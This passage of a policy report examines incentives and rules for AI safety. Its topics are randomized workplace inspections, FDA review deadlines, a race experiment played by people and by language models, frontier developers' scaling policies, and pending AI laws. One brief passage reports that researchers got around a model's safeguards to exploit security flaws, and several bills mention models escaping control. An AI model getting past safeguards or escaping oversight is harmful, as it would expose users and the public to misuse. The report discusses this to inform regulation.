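| Customers | Errors in their own use | Until they can change supplier | Mainly failures that affect their own work | Can leave | Weak if their own service still works |
| Insurers | Claims, and the results of any inspections | Often a year, until renewal | Up to the limit of the policy | Can raise premiums or refuse cover | Strong where they inspect |

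### Why a clean record proves little

Voters and investors can't learn much about a rare catastrophe by waiting to see whether it happens. Suppose a careful company has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a reckless one has a 1% chance. The careful company has a 99% chance of a clean record after ten years, and the reckless one has a 90% chance. An observer who first thought a company equally likely to be either type should, after ten clean years, think there is a 52% chance that it is careful. Raising this to 95% would take about 330 years without a disaster.

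A disaster would be much more informative, since the reckless company is ten times as likely to cause one. But that information comes after the harm, and if the harm is great enough, nobody will be able to use it.

The same arithmetic weakens the electoral incentive. Suppose a president can take a precaution that reduces the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Over a four-year term, the chance falls from 3.9% to 2.0%. If a disaster would reduce the president's chance of re-election by 30 percentage points, the precaution improves that chance by only about 0.6 points. A president who expects annoyance at the precaution to reduce it by a full point has an electoral reason to skip the precaution, even though it halves the danger.

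Common accidents, however, happen often enough at airlines and chemical companies for passengers, insurers and regulators to compare one company with another. Experience of frequent small failures can help with rare large ones, but only if both have similar causes. A chatbot that makes fewer factual errors, for example, may be just as likely to help someone attack a power grid.

### What investors can lose

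Even investors who understood the danger perfectly would not take all of it into account. Shavell's argument about firms that can't pay for the harm they cause applies even more strongly to their shareholders, who keep the profits if a gamble succeeds and whose other wealth is protected by limited liability if the company goes bankrupt. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can take a risk that has a 95% chance of adding $100 billion to its value and a 5% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm and bankrupting it. On average, the shareholders gain $70 billion, while the rest of the world suffers $250 billion of expected harm, less whatever the bankrupt company can pay.

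Lenders have a somewhat better incentive. They receive the same interest however well a new model sells, and they may not get their money back if the company fails, so they should dislike such gambles. But they too can't lose more than they lent, and a lender whose loan is secured by a data center might recover most of it.

Private ownership removes another source of pressure, a daily share price that falls when bad news appears, and investors may have to wait months for a chance to sell. But a private investor with a board seat may learn about a failed safety test that public shareholders never hear of. Going public doesn't necessarily give investors more control, because founders can keep most of the votes. When the developer is a division of a large company such as Alphabet, the parent's share price also reflects advertising and many other businesses.

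Large pension and index funds are a partial exception. They own shares in most of the economy, so an AI catastrophe would also damage their other investments. This gives them a financial reason to want more caution than a founder whose wealth is in one company. But a fund that owns shares in every major developer also profits from the race as a whole, and its stake in each one is usually too small for it to decide when a model is ready for release.

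## Experiments and natural experiments: inspections, review deadlines and simulated AI races

Between 1996 and 2006, safety inspectors in California randomly chose some of the workplaces they visited. If injuries later fell more at these workplaces than at similar ones, the inspections probably caused the difference.

### Random inspections

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for inspection. After the inspections, the injury rate fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for the injury rate and 8% to 51% for the cost. The inspected firms did not detectably lose jobs or sales and were no more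 likely to close.

The US Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the study's causal evidence as only moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which inspectors drew firms, so they built their own comparison group by matching firms on industry and region. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on their list, and a few of the skipped firms may have ended up in the comparison group. But injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

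The same researchers later studied a federal program that used a true lottery to select workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Being selected reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Only about 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected, so the effect of an inspection was a reduction of about 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Again, the researchers found no significant effect on business.

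The journal version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel 2023), reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. The smaller figure of 0.8 follows the plan that the researchers registered in advance, so there is less reason to suspect them of picking a favorable analysis. It is probably too low, because inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery within three years of the draw. Even at 0.8 injuries per inspection, the agency spent only about $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

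Every workplace in these studies was subject to the same safety law, whether or not an inspector came, so the lottery tested the effect of enforcement rather than of the law itself. The results support the view that a rule changes conduct more when someone checks. Both groups knew an inspector might come, so the comparison doesn't measure any effect of that knowledge.

Johnson and colleagues also estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most. It could have prevented nearly as many by choosing those with the highest expected number of injuries. The second method needs only a forecast of injuries, so a legislature could write it into a rule and leave inspectors little discretion over where to go.

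Such a study would be hard to repeat with frontier developers. A reduction of 0.8 injuries, or 4%, implies that a typical workplace in the federal study had about 20 serious injuries in four years. Even with thousands of such workplaces, the main result fell just short of statistical significance. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the harm that matters most may happen once or never. A lottery of AI inspections could show whether inspected companies skipped fewer tests or left fewer security holes, but researchers would have to assume that these changes made a catastrophe less likely.

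### Deadlines for the drug regulator

A review deadline limits the regulator's discretion instead of the company's. Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no binding deadline for deciding on a new drug, and critics said it was too slow. Under a law passed that year, drug companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return it has to review nine out of ten drugs on time. If it misses that target, it may lose tens of millions of dollars in fees. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For most others, it was 12 months at first, and a change in 1997 shortened it to 10.

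Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008 to estimate the chance of approval in each month for a drug still under review. Under the six-month deadline, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen by a factor of almost twelve. No such peak existed before the law. For standard drugs, a peak appeared at 12 months and moved to 10 months when the deadline did, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused the peak.

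Whether the rush made drugs less safe is more controversial. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved near the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or its label received a prominent "black box" warning.

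The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted the study had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's records had omitted "a whole bunch" too. He published his data with a 151-page memo. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

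The difference remained after the correction, but these percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the difference noticeably. By Carpenter's count, only 28% of the drugs were approved near the deadline, far below Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides evidently disagreed about more than a few missing warnings.

The 2012 article examined the question again, using data on 337 drugs. It used random effects for the disease each drug treats, and controlled for the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. The last column below is calculated from the article's standard errors.

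| Later problem | Odds for near-deadline drugs, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |

Near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly consistent, although its size is very uncertain.

Congress set the deadline, but the FDA still chose when to approve each drug. Reviewers may take longer over a drug that worries them, so approvals of such drugs could cluster near the deadline even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues got similar results when they compared near-deadline drugs with drugs at the same stage of review before the law. This makes that explanation less likely, but reviewers may still have had doubts that the data don't record.

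The article offers suggestive evidence about how rushing could do harm. Near the end of a review, officials settle the label, which tells doctors about doses and dangers, and may consult a committee of outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had too little time for this work. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before such a committee. Officials have a reason to rush, because missing a deadline gets them into trouble at once, while a bad approval may take years to come to light.

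Officials also rush when no law requires it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. Almost 19% came in December, more than twice the share of an average month, and approvals also increased at the end of each month. American approvals rose before Thanksgiving and Asian ones before Lunar New Year, but not the other way round.

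The drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, including deaths. These drugs did not look more novel or complex than others, and American companies did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision. Cohen and colleagues think officials just want to finish their pending work. If so, abolishing the legal deadline would remove one reason to rush but leave others.

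Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. Delaying a useful drug also harms patients, and an agency that is too cautious might do better if it hurried, so they don't conclude that every review should be slower. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review. They note that two papers, one by the FDA's economists in 2008 and one by other researchers in 2017, challenge the robustness of the original deadline finding.

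So the drug studies give some reason to think that a binding limit on a regulator can lower safety. But that limit is a deadline for making a decision, which is quite different from a cap that forbids a dangerous action. An AI bill that gave officials a fixed time to review a model would carry the same risk. Much would depend on what happened when officials missed the deadline. A late drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. If a developer could release its model whenever officials ran out of time, an overworked agency would let models through without deciding anything, and the drug data are little help in judging how dangerous that would be.

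### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in charge of imaginary companies competing for technological supremacy. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to £5 more.

The participants played in pairs. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. When it ended, the company in front won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

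Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the pair's maximum risk. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, and both players knew which applied to them.

The table gives the expected earnings, in points, that these rules imply for one player in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

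| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players who always choose Safe do much better than two who always choose Unsafe. But either of the Safe players can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once, with only a 10% chance of a setback even at the highest maximum risk. A player who expects the other to do this has a reason to choose Unsafe too.

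From the second round on, the average participant chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher levels and expected people to be more careful at 90%, but they found no difference. The risk participants accepted in an earlier gambling task didn't predict their choices in the race.

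Only the 10% treatment seems to have changed behavior, and the evidence for this is weak. The researchers added it after seeing the first results and ran it on later dates. South Africans made up 69% of its participants but only 23% of those in the 60% treatment. The difference in behavior is no longer statistically significant after controlling for participants' backgrounds and attitudes to risk.

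The rival's behavior mattered more. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. This was the clearest pattern in the experiment, although the researchers had not planned to test it.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the article its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. This pattern did not appear among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Players' positions depended on how both had played so far rather than being assigned, so these figures can't establish causation, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge.

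The experiment shows that people will take a private risk to win a race even when they know exactly how large the risk is. It is also weak evidence against relying on penalties alone, since raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference. But a company that could lose billions of dollars might pay more attention to the odds than someone playing for £2, and it would have months to think and staff to advise it.

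Unlike the players in the experiment, real developers don't know the size of the risk. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. If others bore the harm, people might be more reckless, or they might be more careful out of conscience.

### Language models in the same race

Testing many rules would cost little if language models could stand in for people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game, each against copies of itself. The models' averages over the first five rounds differed widely.

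| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices had little to do with what its rival had just done. Most models' play also varied little, while people ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe.

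Claude Opus 5 reacted much more sharply to the stated risk than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is closer to the theoretical model by Pham and colleagues, in which successful strategies spread through a population and Unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. People's behavior didn't change between those two levels.

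A sentence in the prompt describing the company's executive as keen on risk, rather than very averse to it, also raised the models' share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants, by contrast, played much the same whatever their attitude to risk.

Some models may not understand the game. When Pham and colleagues quizzed a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it stated the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. They did not give this quiz to the seven models in the comparison, which may understand the game much better.

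Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the language models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew, although one might expect that from Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model of the AI race. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is not a fair test of that model.

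Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and do not treat the models as replacements for people. Regulators should be equally careful, because if one sentence in the prompt can make a cautious player reckless, a simulated test of a new rule may mostly measure the effect of the prompt's wording.

### Policy exercises and the missing test of a cap

Role-playing exercises have more realistic roles than the laboratory race but give researchers less control. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams act as governments and AI companies while a facilitator decides the consequences of their choices. In a 2025 article drawing on 43 sessions, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues reported that players often negotiated international agreements but then struggled to maintain them.

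Such a session can reveal a problem nobody had thought of, like a loophole in an agreement. It is poor evidence of how often the problem would arise, because the facilitators shape the story and no comparison group plays under a different rule.

None of the studies in this section tested a binding cap on dangerous conduct. The inspection lotteries varied enforcement, the drug law set a review deadline, and the laboratory race varied the risk to the player. Fernández Domingos and Han leave commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to future experiments.

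A test of Dragu and Polborn's argument would need participants to play the official, the attacker and the community. The community would choose how much to help without seeing how harshly the official was acting. The experimenter would cap the official's harshness in randomly chosen groups, tell everyone in those groups about the cap, and compare the number of successful attacks with the number in the other groups. Huck and Müller's experiment in Berlin tested whether leaders could commit themselves when others saw their choices imperfectly, but no rule bound any of the participants.

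The laboratory race would be easier to adapt. Banning Unsafe for both players would teach us little, because neither could choose it. A more useful experiment would bind one player, tell the other, and observe how the other responds. With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, the free player would earn most by choosing Unsafe once and Safe in every other round, because a half-step lead is enough to win against a rival who can't speed up. By this calculation, a cap on one company would also slow its rival. This depends on the prize going to whoever is ahead by any margin, and a real developer might want a much larger lead.

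## The record so far: frontier developers under voluntary and binding rules

In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. No law had required the promise or prevented its withdrawal, so the company decided how much to limit its own discretion.

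### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI safety levels. A level 3 model was one that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training one, Anthropic would make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model. Before deploying one, it would ask experts to try to get dangerous help from the model, and would go ahead only if they failed. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

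A footnote in this first version ruled out treating a dangerous model as acceptable because competitors' models were dangerous too. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments.

Even this strict version was not a binding limit, because Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company.

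By May 2025, Anthropic had weakened its rule about rivals. It still promised to pause training a new model if that model matched the capabilities of an existing one that did not yet have its required security. But a footnote now let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

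That same month, Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time. It also narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that hold a model. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees who might steal one.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further, and Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for it. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not good evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules.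 A company acting alone might also be unable to meet the requirements for the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the strongest of RAND's security standards was "currently not possible". The company could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

The main argument was about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, contains a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" on its own. If one developer paused and the others did not, Anthropic argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now includes these promises about competitors:

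| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
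| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A highly capable model is, roughly, one that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

The table leaves out the case where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The race models predict the most danger in this case, and Anthropic's only commitment here is to "strongly consider" pausing. The company has also stressed that it remains free to pause whenever it likes. That does not reassure rivals, because a company with no policy is equally free to pause.

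Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles the conditional pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model and has the same weakness. The promise depends on what Anthropic can see of its rivals, so a single careless, or merely secretive, competitor is enough to cancel it.

Outside readers disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company dropped the pause commitment but did not lower any safeguard already in place. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, since it promises to make a good argument for safety but also decides what counts as one.

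But outsiders can now see more. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and gives the full text to at least 200 employees. For its most capable models, outside reviewers must comment publicly on these reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers and can require such a review for other reports. The reviewers have no power to stop a release, though their comments can embarrass the company.

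It is hard to know how much the old promise achieved. Anthropic credits it with speeding up work on filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic (2026) also admits, on its page of policy updates, to small lapses in the first year, including a round of tests finished three days late. It responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. By the company's account, as of July 2026 no developer had paused for safety while others carried on. We therefore can't tell from the record whether Anthropic would have kept its promise if that had meant pausing while its competitors continued.

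### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI said in its December 2023 Preparedness Framework that it would deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would stop developing a model if that risk was "critical".

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, admit publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

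These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk may also be easy to meet once a dangerous model is on the market. Suppose the first unsafe model creates a 5% chance of disaster and each later one adds half a percentage point. Ten later models would double the risk to 10%, even though each company could truthfully call its own addition small.

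Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on an online forum, called the framework itself a weak commitment because OpenAI was vague about how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked and had not yet decided how to respond to models with the most dangerous capabilities.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without them. In February 2025 it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

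Within about a year, all three companies had written down that rivals' behavior could affect their safeguards. An Anthropic executive, quoted by Semafor, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. The documents are poor evidence of motives, because the same clauses and reasons could come from a company that wants restraint but can't risk it unless others join in, or from one that simply wants fewer restrictions.

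### What the statutes require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later.

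| Law | Duty or power | Type |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model | Disclosure |
| SB 53 | Follow the published framework | Process |
| SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Disclosure |
| SB 53 | Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | Disclosure |
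| RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework | Disclosure and process |
| RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| EU AI Act | Document each model and summarize its training data | Disclosure |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Test the model, reduce serious risks and protect it from theft | Process |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Report serious incidents | Disclosure |
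| EU AI Act | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Limit on release |

Only the rule in the last row restricts release directly, and it gives the Commission discretion instead of fixing a limit in advance. Both American states considered a fixed limit. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act in 2025, but it was removed in negotiations with the governor.

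SB 53 makes a company's promises legally enforceable. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But it may rewrite the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework therefore constrains employees, much as the Bush administration's protocols constrained its interrogators, but company leaders can still lift its limits on their own.

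Laws that let a state fine developers for breaking their own promises may also lead companies to promise less, since modest promises are easier to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI now use separate documents for their voluntary policies and for how they meet their legal duties. According to OpenAI (2026), its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law, while a new Frontier Governance Framework explains how it complies with the law. This separation probably makes it harder for a state to enforce the more ambitious promises.

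The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, comes a little closer to a limit. Signatories agree to continue with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, subject to the Commission's supervision.

More state laws are on the way or already in place. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as transparency laws. Amodei had supported all three because he thought rules written before the risks were clear would miss the real dangers. By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation. Anthropic's draft federal bill borrows language from recent California AI laws, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts.

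### An order, an export control and an accord

The federal government has relied on discretion and voluntary agreements. In May 2026, President Trump was about to sign an executive order subjecting AI models to an extended government review. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that his adviser David Sacks persuaded him to scrap it, and that Trump later signed a slimmer version at the urging of his chief of staff and the Treasury secretary.

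That order, dated June 2, requires agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly says the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval.

That same month, the Commerce Department nonetheless placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit security flaws. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of June.

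Defenders of discretion could point to this episode, because officials acted quickly on a danger that no AI statute covered and soon reversed their decision. But they used a trade law that fit the problem poorly, and the effects were much broader than the order. Researchers may also have learned that reporting a flaw can take a product off the market, which could discourage reports in the way Dragu and Polborn's model predicts. Finding out would take years of data on such reports.

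In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused mainly on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and said that month that the only AI regulation the country needs is a "strong and smart president". This argument for executive discretion depends entirely on who holds the office.

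### Who could stop a release

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. The main proposals differ on who would make the decision.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Speed | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | An emergency, such as loss of control over a model | Companies report incidents within 15 days | Officials must consult the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies |
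| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Every covered model, before release or after a major change | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The developer may deploy if the review runs late |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Outside evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | The judge must agree first |
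| Senate negotiators' plan | The federal government; details undecided | A model that the government considers unsafe | Undecided | The company can challenge the decision in court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress for superintelligence; a new department for other advanced models | Superintelligence, or any model above certain technical thresholds | No release before approval | Not yet clear from public accounts |

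The FRONTIER Act is missing from the table because the dispute over it is about which government makes the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws. The original version would limit states' discretion and could leave developers with more freedom if the federal rules turned out to be weak.

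The AI Kill Switch Act would limit developers by imposing a fixed duty to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would also expand the government's discretion, because officials could order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The act would apply only to systems that needed more than $100 million of computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would not cover a dangerous new model that had yet to earn anything.

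The American AI Security Act also moves discretion from developers to officials, but limits how long officials can take. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations to deploy a model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. If the NSA could complete 20 reviews a year and developers submitted 30 new models and major updates, ten would reach the public without a finished review, and they might be the hardest cases. The agency could avoid this by rushing, as American drug reviewers seem to have done near their deadlines. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring a finished review before release, but then a slow or hostile agency could block a safe model indefinitely.

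Anthropic's draft would give the government the least discretion of the proposals in the table. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and other federal agencies would lose the power to do so. The department would need a judge's order, which it did not need for the June export controls, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft requires a foreseeable risk rather than actual harm, so the government might have been able to use the power already, even though Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. But proving such a risk to a judge would be difficult, for the same reason that Anthropic found its own thresholds hard to apply.

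Senate negotiators have discussed the reverse order, in which the government could block a release and the company could then go to court (Rozen 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The order matters most while the court is deciding, because the public bears the risk of delay if the government must sue first, whereas the company's customers and investors bear it if the company must sue. A judge could reduce either problem with a temporary order lasting a few days.

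The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar contains the strictest limit. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, temporarily halt some advanced development, and punish reckless violations with up to 20 years in prison. The ban on superintelligence is a binding limit, since neither a company nor an agency could approve an exception. But the bill would give a new department wide discretion to authorize, modify or disable other advanced models. Officials would also have to judge which systems fell under the ban, which includes any AI capable of carrying out a plan to destroy humanity, a capability that no developer could safely test for directly.

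### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

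Amodei's plan would cover more of a company's work than most of the bills, because it applies to research as well as release. Anthropic had been moving toward this approach for some weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap suggested pairing rules on dangerous deployment with rules on the pace of research.

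Anthropic has also restrained itself voluntarily. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei has suggested that a law might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The longer wait fits the idea that a company will accept a stricter limit if its rivals face it too, though Anthropic may also expect Congress to bargain the number down.

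These steps are the clearest case so far of a frontier developer slowing down voluntarily. They came days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when investors were watching closely, and Amodei called the delays costly. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic can end the delay at any time. It has promised only to review its progress in January and extend the delay if it is not satisfied.

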